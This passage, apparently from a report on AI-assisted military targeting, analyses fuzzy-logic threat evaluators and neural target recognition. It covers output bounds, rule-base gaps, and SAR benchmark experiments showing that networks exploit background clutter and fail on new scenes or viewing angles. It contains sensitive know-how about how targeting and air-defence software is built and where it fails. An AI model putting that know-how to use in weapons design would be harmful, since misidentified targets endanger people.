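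The proofs share an important limitation for targeting, which is that "far" in these theorems means far in the space of input numbers. A truck loaded with pipes on a familiar road may differ from the training images in only a few hundred pixels, so the guarantees of low confidence may not cover it. Meinke and Hein use an adjusted distance because plain pixel distance is a poor measure of how different two images are. The adjusted distance is better, but it still doesn't test whether the object belongs to a known class.

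### The bounds on a fuzzy output

Fuzzy systems have a guarantee that ordinary networks lack. In the form that Nguyen and Le (2014), in *Improving the Interpretability of Support Vector Machines-based Fuzzy Rules*, set out, the output is a weighted average:

output = (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₘzₘ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ)

Here m is the number of rules, z is the fixed output of a rule and w is its strength, meaning how well its conditions fit the current input. The review controller in the previous section works this way.

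A hypothetical threat evaluator has three rules about an aircraft's speed, which give slow aircraft a threat score of 10, medium ones 50 and fast ones 90. The degree to which an aircraft counts as slow falls linearly from 1 at 100 knots to 0 at 300. The degree for "medium" rises from 0 to 1 over the same range and falls back to 0 at 500, while the degree for "fast" rises from 0 at 300 knots to 1 at 500. An aircraft at 250 knots is slow to degree 0.25 and medium to degree 0.75, so its score is the weighted average 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 50 = 40.

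The score always lies between 10 and 90, the smallest and largest rule outputs. Every z is at most 90, so the numerator is at most 90 times the sum of the strengths, and dividing by that sum leaves at most 90. The same argument with the smallest output gives the lower bound. Both bounds hold for any speed, including an absurd one from a faulty sensor, provided that the rule outputs are constants, no strength is negative and at least one is above zero. An auditor can find the bounds by reading the three rule outputs. An alarm set to sound at 95 would never sound, however dangerous the aircraft.

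### Gaps and edges

The conditions in that proof can fail at the edge of the range the designer had in mind. Suppose the radar reports an object at 3,000 knots. The result depends on a detail of how the designer defined "fast":

| Design of the "fast" rule | Score at 3,000 knots |
|---|---|
| Membership stays at 1 above 500 knots, output 90 | 90 |
| Membership returns to 0 at 700 knots, output 90 | Undefined, or a default value |
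| Membership stays at 1 above 500 knots, output 0.2 × speed − 10 | 590 |

In the first design, the edge set saturates. The score is reasonable, but the evaluator treats a fast jet and a missile several times faster as equally fast. In the second, no rule fires, so all the strengths are zero and the formula divides zero by zero. The programmer has to choose an output for this case, and a default of 0 would rank the fastest objects as the least dangerous.

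The third design uses a rule whose output is a linear formula instead of a constant, as is common in Takagi-Sugeno systems. It also gives 90 at 500 knots, but above that speed the score rises without limit, much like the raw scores of a ReLU network. The designer can cap the score at 100, which bounds it again but also brings back saturation.

Bell-shaped (Gaussian) membership curves can also leave gaps on a computer, even though mathematically they never reach zero. If "fast" is a Gaussian curve centred on 500 knots with a width of 50, its value at 3,000 knots is exp(−1250). This is too small for the standard 64-bit number format, so the computer rounds it to zero, and the same division by zero follows.

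Gaps can also occur in the middle of the range. *From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems* (Hüllermeier, 2017) reproduces eight rules that a textile expert wrote to predict how strongly a dye colours polyester. The rules refer to three levels of temperature, two of dyeing time and two of dye concentration, which makes 12 combinations. Although the rules are easy to read, three combinations match none of them, including medium temperature with low concentration at either dyeing time. In practice, overlapping sets may let a neighbouring rule fill part of a gap. These gaps can be found by hand, but no comparable check exists for the weights of an image network.

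Checking the rules for gaps would not catch a rule that covers the situation but gives the wrong answer. The rule that slow aircraft get a score of 10 may have been reasonable when slow objects were mostly light aircraft and weather balloons. An armed drone approaching at 90 knots is slow to degree 1 and gets the lowest score the system can produce. Its speed is well within range, a rule fires at full strength, and the output stays within its bounds. Adding distance or heading as an input would not help if the designer built the same assumption about slow aircraft into the new rules.

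Readability helps here only if the reader knows about such drones. An air-defence officer who has seen them would object to the rule at once, but an auditor who knew only fuzzy logic might approve it. Readable rules don't help an auditor find a mistake if he lacks the same knowledge as the designer who made it.

### Why rule bases grow so quickly

A complete rule base needs one rule for every combination of labels, so the review controller, with three labels on each of its two inputs, has 3 × 3 = 9 rules. Seven inputs is not many for a threat evaluator, but with three labels on each, a complete rule base would have 3⁷ = 2,187 rules. A reviewer who spent one minute on each rule would need more than 36 hours to read them all, and would have to remember the earlier rules while reading the later ones.

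A small image of 128 × 128 pixels has 16,384 inputs. Even with two labels per pixel, dark and bright, a complete rule base would have 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ rules, a number with 4,933 digits. The rules would also be useless to a reader, because knowing that pixel 4,071 is dark doesn't help identify a tank, and different rules would apply if the tank moved slightly to the left.

Designers can leave out conditions that don't matter, as the textile expert did in several of the eight rules. But Hüllermeier argues that the number of rules needed still grows exponentially, or almost exponentially, with the number of inputs, because each rule covers only a small block of the input space. He thinks rule-based systems may become problematic with more than a handful of inputs.

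Splitting the problem into stages helps more. An evaluator could combine four inputs into a "capability" score with 81 rules, three others into an "intent" score with 27, and the two scores into a threat level with 9. This takes 117 rules instead of 2,187, and air-defence staffs already discuss both capability and intent. The saving assumes that the inputs in one group don't affect how the staff should interpret those in the other. A military reader should check this, because a single input, such as altitude, may have that effect. Hüllermeier adds that such systems are difficult to design, that few people have adopted them, and that the stages can make the whole system harder to interpret.

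Deep networks also work in stages, but training determines what the stages represent. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so what it learns about a wheel in one corner also applies in another. It doesn't need a separate rule for each arrangement of pixels. But Rocha and colleagues note that the number of linear pieces a ReLU network needs to approximate a general curved function also rises exponentially with the number of inputs. Networks can handle images because images contain a lot of repeated structure.

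This is why the Army War College design uses both a neural network and rules. Nine rules are enough only because the network, which is unreadable, has already reduced thousands of pixels to one number.

### When a fuzzy system is also a network

Neural and fuzzy components are less distinct than their names suggest. A radial basis function (RBF) network is an older type of neural network in which each unit stores a point. A unit responds most strongly to an input at that point, and its response fades with distance along a Gaussian curve. The network weights the responses and combines them.

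Take a fuzzy rule that applies when the speed is about a and the altitude is about b, with Gaussian curves of the same width σ on suitably scaled inputs. If the system multiplies the two degrees of membership, the strength of the rule is

exp(−(speed − a)² ÷ 2σ²) × exp(−(altitude − b)² ÷ 2σ²) = exp(−distance² ÷ 2σ²)

where "distance" is the distance from the point (a, b). This is exactly the response of an RBF unit that stores that point. If there are as many units as rules, every rule has a constant output and both systems combine the results in the same way, they give the same answer for every input. Jang and Sun published this equivalence in 1993, in a paper that Nguyen and Le cite.

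Readability therefore depends on how a component is written down, not on the function it computes. The same numbers can appear as a table of network weights or as a list of rules with names such as "fast" and "low". The names make the rules readable, if they are accurate. The equivalence also lets engineers train a fuzzy system with methods developed for networks, which is the basis of neuro-fuzzy systems.

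The way a system combines its results affects how it treats unfamiliar inputs. Suppose two Gaussian rules, each 100 knots wide, assign a threat of 50 around 300 knots and 90 around 500 knots. At 1,000 knots both responses are tiny. A fuzzy system that takes the weighted average still gives a score of about 90, because it divides by the sum of the responses and the rule for 500 knots has almost all the weight. An RBF network that adds the weighted responses gives about 0.0003.

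That fading helps a classifier. Hein and colleagues proved that an RBF classifier gives nearly equal confidence to every class far from its training data, because all the raw scores shrink to zero. In a threat evaluator, the same fading would be dangerous, since zero means harmless. An auditor therefore has to know whether a system averages or adds. Leaving out the division simplifies the equivalence with related methods, but Nguyen and Le warn that the fuzzy system also loses some of its readability.

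### Whether rules fitted to data stay readable

Hüllermeier is harsher about fuzzy systems that learn from data, arguing that they are no more interpretable than other kinds of models, and often less so. He accepts that people can understand a small set of rules written by an expert, because the expert starts from ideas already clear to them. But when an algorithm builds the rules, the human becomes a "consumer" of the model.

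He gives several reasons. Accurate fitted models tend to need many rules, which interact in ways that are hard to follow even when each rule is clear. The algorithm places the fuzzy sets where they reduce error, regardless of what people mean by "fast", and a few outliers in the data can shift them. Someone then has to attach words to the resulting curves, and different users may interpret those words differently.

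Nguyen and Le offer an example in support of fitted rules, but it illustrates the problem. Their system uses nine rules to predict the next value of a mathematical series from the previous two. The rules identify each fuzzy set by two numbers instead of a word. If the first number is the width of a Gaussian curve and the second is its centre, the three sets for one input are centred on 0.48, 1.07 and 1.37. The natural labels, low, medium and high, would mislead anyone who read only the words about what the rules do, because the sets are so wide that a value of 1.37 is high to degree 1, medium to degree 0.90 and low to degree 0.28.

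The objection also applies to large systems written by hand. Silva, Freitas and Handschuh (2019), in *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models*, cite the computer scientist Zachary Lipton's argument that an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. They also describe two demands he distinguishes for a readable model: a person should be able to work through the whole calculation, and each part should have an intuitive meaning. A list of 2,187 clear rules is too long to meet the first demand. The nine rules for the mathematical series are few enough to meet it, but their overlapping sets fall short on the second.

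Researchers who work on interpretable fuzzy systems reply that designers can make readability a requirement and measure it. Nguyen and Le list conditions for a readable system. The fuzzy sets should be few and clearly distinct, and together they should cover the whole range of each input. Each rule should use few inputs, and rules with nearly the same conditions should not reach different conclusions.

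Their algorithm measures how distinct two sets are by dividing the area their membership curves share by the total area the curves cover. Identical sets score 1 and separate ones score 0. Two triangular speed sets, each 200 knots wide at the base, score 0.14 if their peaks are 100 knots apart and 0.68 if the peaks are 20 knots apart. The algorithm merges any pair that scores above a chosen limit. In their test, cutting the system from 170 rules to 6 raised the typical error from almost nothing to 0.0076, on a series with values around 1. That is a small loss of accuracy, but the series is smooth and has only two inputs. The same procedure also produced the heavily overlapping sets, so how distinct the final sets are depends heavily on how strict the limit is.

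Fumanal-Idocin, Jamalifard and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Interpreting Contrastive Embeddings in Specific Domains with Fuzzy Rules*, impose stricter limits. They allow at most 15 rules with three conditions each, and they fix the sets as low, medium and high before the algorithm chooses any rules. They can also add a penalty for larger rule bases. In one test, the rules had to sort 51 comments from stroke patients into groups. Average accuracy was 0.64 with the penalty and between 0.66 and 0.70 without it, and the penalty removed about one rule from an average of five or six. The rules were short, but some were poor, including one that was right in only 10 per cent of the cases where it applied.

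These constraints address the complaint about size and much of the complaint about labels, but they do not make a rule true. Hüllermeier mentions a compromise that suits targeting better, in which an expert writes the rules and an algorithm adjusts only the numbers. The reader can then judge whether each rule makes military sense, but still has to look at the curves that define the labels. Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues define "high" from the data, so that the label applies fully to the top fifth of recorded values. If one threat evaluator defined "fast" in this way from recordings of airliners and another from recordings of fighter jets, both would use the same word but rank the same aircraft differently.

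## Benchmark experiments on neural target recognition

Mathematics can show that a recognition network may fail on unfamiliar images, but experiments are needed to measure how often it does. Researchers run these experiments on benchmarks, which are shared sets of labelled images with an agreed split between training and testing. The best-known benchmark for military vehicles uses synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds an image of the ground from a moving platform, day or night and in any weather. In a SAR image, a vehicle appears as a group of bright points with a dark radar shadow behind it, and the surrounding ground appears as a grainy texture that radar engineers call clutter.

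Experiments going back two decades have found that recognition software uses the clutter around a vehicle to classify it, although the clutter should have no bearing on whether the vehicle is a tank or a truck. Researchers call this kind of cue a shortcut, meaning one that separates the classes in the training data but is not the property engineers wanted the network to learn.

### The two benchmarks

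The US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released the MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) radar images in the 1990s. The standard test covers ten vehicles, including T-62 and T-72 tanks, several armoured personnel carriers, a howitzer, a truck and a bulldozer. Networks train on 3,671 images taken at a depression angle (the radar's angle below the horizontal) of 17 degrees and are tested on 3,203 taken at 15 degrees. The view therefore barely changes, and the vehicles stand on similar flat grassland in both sets. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of the studies in this field still rely on MSTAR, although networks already score close to 99 per cent on it.

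Liu and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology built ATRNet-STAR as a harder successor. A drone-mounted radar imaged 40 types of civilian vehicle, from small cars to buses and special-purpose trucks, in five scenes: city, factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil. It recorded them at depression angles of 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees, in two frequency bands and four polarisations (orientations of the radar waves). Many vehicles are off-centre in the images, and buildings or trees partly hide some vehicles. The published total of 194,324 images includes nearly every image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems.

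The standard test divides the images at random, 70 per cent for training and 30 per cent for testing, so both sets cover the same conditions. Other tests change one condition at a time. Liu and colleagues tried ten classification networks on each, and the best scores differ enormously:

| Difference between training and test images | Best accuracy of ten networks |
|---|---|
| None (random division) | 96.4% |
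| Frequency band | 89.2% |
| Polarisation | 84.6% |
| Depression angle (15 degrees in training; 30, 45 and 60 in the test) | 43.1% |
| Scene (simple in training, cluttered in the test) | 33.6% |
| Side from which the radar saw the vehicle (60 of 360 degrees in training, the rest in the test) | 29.0% |

The vehicle types are the same in every row. A buyer who saw only the first figure could not have guessed the last three.

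### Accuracy with the vehicle removed

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured how much of a benchmark score a network can reach from the ground alone. In each 128-by-128-pixel image, Shaya set every pixel in a square centred on the vehicle to zero, then trained and tested a network on the rest. For a second network, Shaya did the reverse, keeping only the pixels inside the square. Both networks were ConvNeXt-Small, a modern image network already trained on ordinary photographs. Shaya trained each version three times with different random seeds, which vary the chance elements of training, and averaged the results.

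| Benchmark (standard test) | Whole image | Vehicle removed | Vehicle only | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |

In the MSTAR test with the vehicle removed, a mask 96 pixels wide left only a frame of grass, 16 pixels deep, around the edge of the image. The network still identified the right vehicle in about 73 per cent of images. A smaller mask, 64 pixels wide, raised this only to 74.9 per cent, so the useful information is not concentrated right beside the vehicle. The effect does not depend on a large network, since a small one that Shaya trained from scratch scored 61.8 per cent with the 16-pixel frame and 39.9 per cent with a frame 8 pixels deep.

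A mask alone can help identify the vehicle it hides, so Shaya took several steps to prevent this. A mask cut to fit each vehicle would reveal its size, so all the masks in a test have the same dimensions. Shaya also adjusted each image's contrast using only the visible pixels, so that a bright hidden vehicle could not affect the brightness of the ground. In ATRNet-STAR, where the mask follows an off-centre vehicle, the mask's position might also be a clue. A network given only that position scored 5.2 per cent, which is above chance but far below 63.3.

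There are two reasons to doubt the 63.3 per cent figure. First, the mask probably left the ends of some shadows, and of the longest vehicles, visible. A truck 3 metres high casts a radar shadow about 11 metres long at a depression angle of 15 degrees, while the 80-pixel mask reaches only about 5 or 6 metres from the vehicle's centre. Second, the random division of the images may have made the task too easy. The drone recorded each view in four polarisations, and a random division will often put one of them in the training set and another in the test set. The network could then identify a vehicle by matching the ground around it to a training image. This would still be a shortcut, but it would result as much from how the benchmark divides its images as from which vehicles appear in which landscapes.

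The vehicle alone is enough for a score of 98.5 per cent and the ground alone for 73.3 per cent, so a network given both could use either. Shaya's retrained networks show that the ground contains information that helps identify the vehicle, but not whether a network trained on whole images uses it. The figures therefore do not mean that three quarters of the usual MSTAR score comes from the ground.

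### Earlier evidence on clutter

Shaya summarises the long history of research into whether methods tested on MSTAR recognise targets or the background clutter around them. In 2004 and 2005, before deep networks, Schumacher and two co-authors found that several recognition methods scored well by exploiting clutter shared by the training and test images. They warned against extrapolating MSTAR results to real conditions. Zhou and colleagues later trained a network on clutter alone and reached more than 40 per cent accuracy.

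Belloni and colleagues came closer to measuring how much a classifier actually uses the clutter. They took one that was 98 per cent accurate on whole images and removed the clutter from the test images only. Accuracy fell to 33 per cent, almost as low as the 27 per cent they got by hiding the vehicle. Some of that fall may have occurred because the classifier had never seen a vehicle surrounded by blank pixels. Geng and colleagues replaced the test clutter with other clutter, which looks more natural than blank pixels, and accuracy still fell to between 50 and 60 per cent.

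Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, investigated why networks trained on MSTAR rely partly on the background to identify vehicles. The MSTAR vehicles all stood on flat grass, but the height, density and water content of the vegetation affect how strongly the ground reflects radar. Some classes therefore stand out from their background more than others, and the pattern is almost the same in the training and test sets. A network can learn that a vehicle on relatively bright ground is probably one of a few types. Li and colleagues used Shapley values, which divide a score among the parts of an input, and attributed between 27 and 50 per cent of the decision to background clutter in eight networks. All eight scored above 92 per cent on the test, so their accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

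In ATRNet-STAR, the collection plan is part of the cause. Only 11 of the 40 vehicle types appear in the woodland and bare-soil scenes, so a network that recognises bare soil can rule out the other 29 from the background alone.

### A change of scene

The scene-change test in ATRNet-STAR gives better evidence than erasing or swapping clutter, because the vehicles were actually in different places. Networks are trained on images from sandstone and bare soil, then tested on images from the city, the factory and the woodland. Shaya repeated the masking experiment on this test and also scored each network on held-out images from the training scenes.

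| Input | Held-back images from the training scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle removed | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

With the vehicle removed, accuracy fell from 75.6 per cent to 6.9 per cent on images from elsewhere, so what the network had learned about the ground was almost useless there. This also makes it less likely that shadows extending beyond the mask supplied most of the information. If they had, accuracy should have fallen less.

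Hiding the ground raised accuracy in the new scenes by 8 points, with gains in all three. It would have made little difference if the networks trained on whole images had ignored the ground, so they were evidently using it, and this caused errors in the new scenes.

Still, 8 points is a small part of a fall of 74. Accuracy dropped from 94.7 to 30.8 per cent even with most of the ground hidden, so on these figures the background shortcut cannot explain most of the failure. Liu and colleagues point to trees and buildings, which block the radar's view of some vehicles and add their own reflections to those of others. The "vehicle only" images also contain plenty of ground, because the typical vehicle fits in a box 45 pixels square, less than a third of the area of Shaya's 80-pixel window. A tighter mask might recover more than 8 points, but nobody has yet reported that test.

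The 96.8 per cent figure came from images the network had not trained on, which is the normal way to test a classifier. A developer who tested on images held back from a single collection would get a similar figure and could report it in good faith, but a unit that moved to another town might get a figure closer to 23 per cent. The sample model card in the Army War College monograph relies on the same kind of test.

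### A network that learned from radar images

ConvNeXt was first trained on photographs, so a network first trained on radar images might rely more on the vehicle. The developers of one such network, SARATR-X, first trained it to fill in hidden parts of about 180,000 SAR images, and others can then adapt it to a particular recognition task. Networks that learn from a broad collection before anyone adapts them are called foundation models.

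Shaya adapted SARATR-X to both benchmarks and found that it depended on the ground more than ConvNeXt did. On whole images the two were practically equal, with 99.1 per cent each on MSTAR, and 91.3 for SARATR-X and 90.8 for ConvNeXt on ATRNet-STAR. With the vehicle removed, SARATR-X scored 79.2 per cent on MSTAR and 67.5 on ATRNet-STAR, compared with 73.3 and 63.3 for ConvNeXt. The difference appeared with every random seed. Shaya suggests that a network learns a great deal about ground texture by filling in missing terrain, but did not test this.

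Radar training did not solve the problem of new scenes either. In Shaya's tests, SARATR-X scored 16.8 per cent on whole images from new scenes and 26.1 per cent when it saw only the vehicle. Its ranking against ConvNeXt probably depends on the details of training, because Liu and colleagues found the opposite order, with 19.5 per cent for SARATR-X and 16.5 for ConvNeXt. Shaya also had to enlarge the images from 128 to 224 pixels to suit SARATR-X, and tried only one way of adapting it. In Liu and colleagues' tests, it was the best of the ten networks when the frequency band or polarisation changed. That makes it a reasonable choice for a force changing its radar, but it offers no such benefit to a force moving to new terrain.

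### Gaps in the viewing angle

Shaya next kept the scenes the same and varied the depression angle. ATRNet-STAR has images from four angles, which allow 14 training sets containing one, two or three angles. Shaya trained each network on one of these sets and tested it on the remaining angles. Every training set had 230 images per vehicle type, regardless of how many angles it included.

Accuracy averaged 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83 to 89 per cent on held-back images from that angle.

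Individual results varied widely around the averages, ranging from 37 to 73 per cent at a gap of 15 degrees. Networks trained at 30 degrees and tested at 45, or the reverse, did fairly well, scoring 71 or 72 per cent, but one trained at 45 degrees scored only 42 per cent at 60. A plausible reason is that shadows and the pattern of bright points change fastest when the radar points steeply downward, though Shaya did not test this.

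Training on more angles did not help. At a 15-degree gap, networks trained at one, two and three angles averaged 57.9, 57.5 and 56.3 per cent. Adding a distant angle could even lower the score. A network trained only at 30 degrees scored 71.0 per cent at 45 degrees, while one trained on the same number of images, half at 30 degrees and half at the less useful 15 degrees, scored 63.9.

Extra angles might still be worth having with a larger collection. Liu and colleagues' results partly test the effect of more data. Their ConvNeXt, trained on 24,361 images at 15 degrees, about three times as many as Shaya used, scored 63, 45 and 21 per cent at 30, 45 and 60 degrees. Shaya's scored 55, 41 and 22. The extra images helped at 30 degrees but made no real difference at 60. The standard MSTAR test has a gap of only 2 degrees between training and test angles, so it can show almost nothing about this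 kind of failure.

### A library with some vehicles missing

Armed forces compare radar images with a reference library of known vehicles, but these libraries have gaps. A force may have images of its own trucks from every angle but only a few views of a foreign launcher, all from shallow angles. Shaya simulated these gaps by training networks on images of 30 of the 40 vehicle types at two angles and images of the other 10 types at only one. It then tested the networks on all 40 types at the second angle. Shaya rotated the groups so that every type was at some point missing the second angle in training.

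| Training angle of the missing types → test angle | Accuracy when no type has images at the test angle | Missing types, when the other 30 have them | The other 30 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° → 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% |
| 15° → 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% |
| 15° → 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% |

Completing the library for most vehicles made recognition worse for the rest. At the widest gap, accuracy on the missing types fell from 22.4 to 9.0 per cent. Shaya attributes this to the network learning to treat the appearance of a steep view as evidence for one of the 30 types it has seen from that angle. The size of the effect depended on which vehicles were missing, and accuracy in individual runs at that gap ranged from 2.7 to 13.1 per cent.

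In nearly all of their errors, the networks chose a vehicle from the completed part of the library. At the widest gap, they mislabelled 89.5 per cent of the images of missing vehicles as one of the 30 others, which made up about 98 per cent of their mistakes. They still identified those 30 types reasonably well at the same angle, so staff who judged the networks by these results would have had little reason to distrust them.

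Shaya calls these errors confident misidentifications but reports no confidence scores. Those scores matter for a design like the Army War College's review controller, which may let a wrong label past the analysts if its confidence score is high.

Shaya proposes a rule that does not use the network's confidence. The operators know the radar's angle, so software can calculate each candidate vehicle's distance to the nearest library image and pass the detection to an analyst when that distance is large. The calculation is simple enough for anyone to understand, and it could give the fuzzy controller the measure of familiarity it lacks.

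The rule has to cover every vehicle type that might be present, though, not only the one the network predicts. In the failure above, the network predicted a type that had library images at the right angle, so checking that type alone would find no gap. If the software checks all 40 types, one type with no library images at a given angle is enough to send every image from that angle to an analyst. A unit could reduce the load by listing the types it expects in the area, but the list might omit one that turns up.

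### Attempts to remove the shortcut

The simplest remedy is segmentation, which means cutting out the vehicle and discarding the ground. This reduces accuracy very little on MSTAR. In a 2018 paper that Shaya cites, Heiligers and Huizing reported 97.2 per cent accuracy with the vehicle alone and 97.6 per cent with the whole image. In the field, however, software has to find the vehicle's outline first. In *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023), Dong, Han and colleagues object that this is difficult when vehicles have irregular shapes and unknown sizes, and that the process can lose detail. A tight cut would also remove the shadow, which is useful evidence about shape. In Heiligers and Huizing's test, the shadow alone gave 77.0 per cent accuracy.

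A network can also learn segmentation as a second task during training. HDANet, from the same laboratory as ATRNet-STAR, does this and had the best score in new scenes, 33.6 per cent. In the woodland it scored 27.6 per cent, against 4.2 for ConvNeXt. But it did worse than ConvNeXt on the standard test, with 89.1 per cent against 96.0, and when the depression angle changed, with 32.9 against 43.1. LDSF, another of the ten networks, uses the phase of the radar signal as well as its strength and shows a similar trade-off. It scored 29.7 per cent in new scenes but only 28.3 at new depression angles, because phase is more sensitive to the geometry of the view.

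Other researchers leave the ground in the image and try to make it uninformative. Geng and colleagues trained networks on vehicles with different clutter pasted around them, and Peng and colleagues trained a network to represent a vehicle the same way whatever clutter surrounded it. Li and colleagues rescaled the clutter so that vehicles of every class were, on average, about 3.5 to 5 times as bright as their surroundings. The networks then relied less on clutter, but the larger ones still used its texture, which the rescaling had left intact. Differences in contrast were therefore only one cause of the shortcut.

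In *SAR-ATR Using EO-based Deep Networks*, Kreucher trained networks on simulated radar images and tested them on real ones from the MSTAR flights. One way of preparing the images kept only the 400 brightest of each image's 16,384 pixels, in six levels of brightness, which removed nearly all of the ground. This generally gave better results than the simple scaling that engineers use for photographs. Kreucher's explanation is that simple scaling lets a few extremely bright pixels dominate the training, but the experiment did not separate this effect from that of removing the ground.

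Dong and colleagues' causal regulariser treats the ground as a confounder, something that creates a misleading association between the image and the label. An added module learns weights for the network's internal features, which should strengthen those that describe the vehicle and weaken those that describe the ground. Dong and colleagues report that adding the regulariser to existing networks improved those networks' results on MSTAR. In a preliminary experiment, they also found that accuracy fell steadily as they let more ground into the image. Shaya's networks did slightly better with the ground than without it (99.1 against 98.5 per cent), so the effect of the ground may depend on the network and how it was trained.

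MSTAR is a poor test of any of these remedies. The ground in its images helps a network identify the target, so a method that made the network ignore the ground might lower its score, and a higher score does not necessarily mean the network will work in a new place. Swapping the clutter in the test images is a better but still artificial check. According to Shaya, the earlier studies of the bias, including those of Geng, Peng and Dong, all used MSTAR. Of these remedies, only HDANet and the simple mask have results from a real change of scene, and both still got about two thirds of the vehicles wrong.

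### Other datasets and sonar

Milligan (2026), in *On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset*, similarly recommends MSTAR for learning to build classifiers but not for checking whether they are robust. Every image has one vehicle, in the centre, at a fixed scale and on a plain background. A network can exploit all of these regularities, none of which will hold in the field. Milligan also examined how a trained network represented vehicles seen from a narrow range of directions and found tight, well-separated clusters for most classes, a sign that the task is easy.

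The argument is sound, but the paper's most striking figure is not reliable enough to use. Milligan reports that a network's accuracy fell from 93 per cent on MSTAR to 41 per cent on ATRNet-STAR. The ATRNet-STAR results list ten military vehicles, but the dataset of that name by Liu and colleagues contains only civilian ones, and Milligan cites a 2020 Air Force report as the dataset's source. Four of the listed vehicles, including the T-72, are also absent from the MSTAR results. The same network supposedly produced both sets of results, but a network cannot return a label it never learned. Milligan describes the work as in progress, and a later version may resolve these discrepancies.

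Target recognition networks also make errors on sonar images. Synthetic aperture sonar uses sound to build images of the seabed, in much the same way as synthetic aperture radar uses radio waves, and navies use recognition software to search them. Gerg and Monga (2022), in *Preliminary Results on Distribution Shift Performance of Deep Networks*, inserted real targets into real backgrounds, in combinations absent from the networks' training data. The resulting images easily fooled the networks but were trivial for human operators to interpret. Small distortions that are common in sonar also caused errors, and the size of the effect varied widely with the network and how it was trained. Gerg and Monga think this may help explain why changing a sonar system sometimes forces engineers to retrain a network completely.

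The comparison with human operators shows that people could read the new images. The radar studies above have no such comparison. Some of the woodland images in ATRNet-STAR may be unreadable to an analyst too, in which case the score of 23 per cent overstates how far the network falls short of a person.

Sonar researchers have also tried to improve how networks perform on unfamiliar images. Gerg and Cotner (2023), in *A Perceptual Metric Prior on Deep Latent Space*, trained a network to arrange its internal representations to mimic human judgements of similarity, and reported good performance on unfamiliar sonar images even with little training data. Moore, Hurt and Malof (2026), in *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery*, tested networks of different sizes on three sites, leaving one site out of the training data each time. Larger networks often did substantially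 better at the omitted site and never did worse.

That seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who found that larger networks relied more on ground texture. A difference between the tasks may explain this. Moore and colleagues asked only whether a patch of seabed contained a target, and their training data included many patches without one, so the same kind of background appeared under both labels and was little help in telling them apart. In MSTAR, every image contains a vehicle, and the grass around it correlates with its class. If this explanation is right, how people collect and label images matters more than network size.

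### How far the results apply to fielded systems

Shaya's paper is a single-author preprint, and some of its findings are better supported than others. The MSTAR result agrees with twenty years of earlier work, and the 22.8 per cent figure for new scenes falls within the range that Liu and colleagues found. The partial-library effect and SARATR-X's reliance on the ground come only from these experiments. Shaya wrote the code with help from Anthropic's Claude and has published it, so others can rerun the tests.

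Neither benchmark combines military vehicles with a real change of scene, because MSTAR covers only grassland and ATRNet-STAR only civilian vehicles. Telling 40 civilian types apart is also a different problem from telling a tank from a truck. Some of ATRNet-STAR's types are small cars from different manufacturers, which would rarely matter if confused in targeting. Overall accuracy treats that error the same as mistaking a bus for a truck, so a network that scores 23 per cent on exact types might do considerably better on broad categories. Shaya's tests also contain no objects like the combine harvester, for which none of the network's labels is correct.

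The benchmark percentages are not estimates of the error rate of any weapon system, including Maven, whose best-documented detections come from satellite and drone imagery. A classified library may contain far more images per vehicle, and a fielded system may combine several passes or add video before it assigns a label, all of which could raise accuracy. An enemy who hides vehicles under nets or trees would lower it. However, if a force photographed each foreign vehicle at one or two test ranges, its library would have the same link between vehicle and ground as MSTAR. The library's owners could check for this with the masking test, which needs only two extra training runs for each setting.

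## Experiments on fuzzy and neuro-fuzzy evaluators

A radar image of a T-72 has a correct label, so researchers can count how often a network gets it right. There is no such label for how dangerous an approaching aircraft is, or for whether the civilian harm expected from a strike is excessive, so anyone testing a fuzzy evaluator first has to decide what counts as a right answer. This step is often missing from published experiments. Most are small and compare the system's results on simulated air raids or invented cases with its designers' own expectations or the opinions of a few experts.

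### A published rule base for air defence

Azimirad and Haddadnia (2015), in *Target threat assessment using fuzzy sets theory*, describe a fuzzy system that rates the threat an aircraft poses to a warship, on a scale from 0 to 1. It has eleven inputs. Six are measurements, including visibility and the reach of the aircraft's weapons (its weapon envelope). The other five are yes-or-no answers, such as whether the aircraft has fired and whether an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) check marks it as hostile. Four of the measurements describe how the aircraft is moving:

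| Input | Labels | Top of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow, medium, fast | 1,400 knots |
| Altitude | Low, medium, high | 50,000 feet |
| Range | Close, medium, far | 200 nautical miles |
| Closest point of approach (how near the aircraft will pass on its present course) | Close, medium, far | 200 feet |

The first rule uses only four inputs. If altitude is low, speed is fast, range is close and the closest point of approach is close, then the threat rating is very high. Each label, such as "low" or "fast", has a triangular membership curve.

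A complete rule base would need at least 10,368 rules, but the system has only 331 because a rule can ignore inputs, as the first rule does. The paper prints eight of the system's rules, about 2 per cent.

A reader can find something to question even in a set of eight rules. Two of them cover an aircraft that is low, slow and close. The threat is very low if the ship is outside the aircraft's weapon envelope and high if the ship is inside it. This makes sense for telling a light aircraft from a helicopter with missiles. But an attack drone that crashes into its target never releases a weapon, so its rating depends on the weapon envelope someone chose to enter for it.

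The scale for the closest point of approach also looks questionable, and a reader can see this without running the software. It ends at 200 feet, but an aircraft that will pass one kilometre from the ship is far beyond that limit. Unless the designers meant a larger unit, most real aircraft would fall outside the scale, where the result depends on how they drew the last curve.

### Tests on simulated tracks

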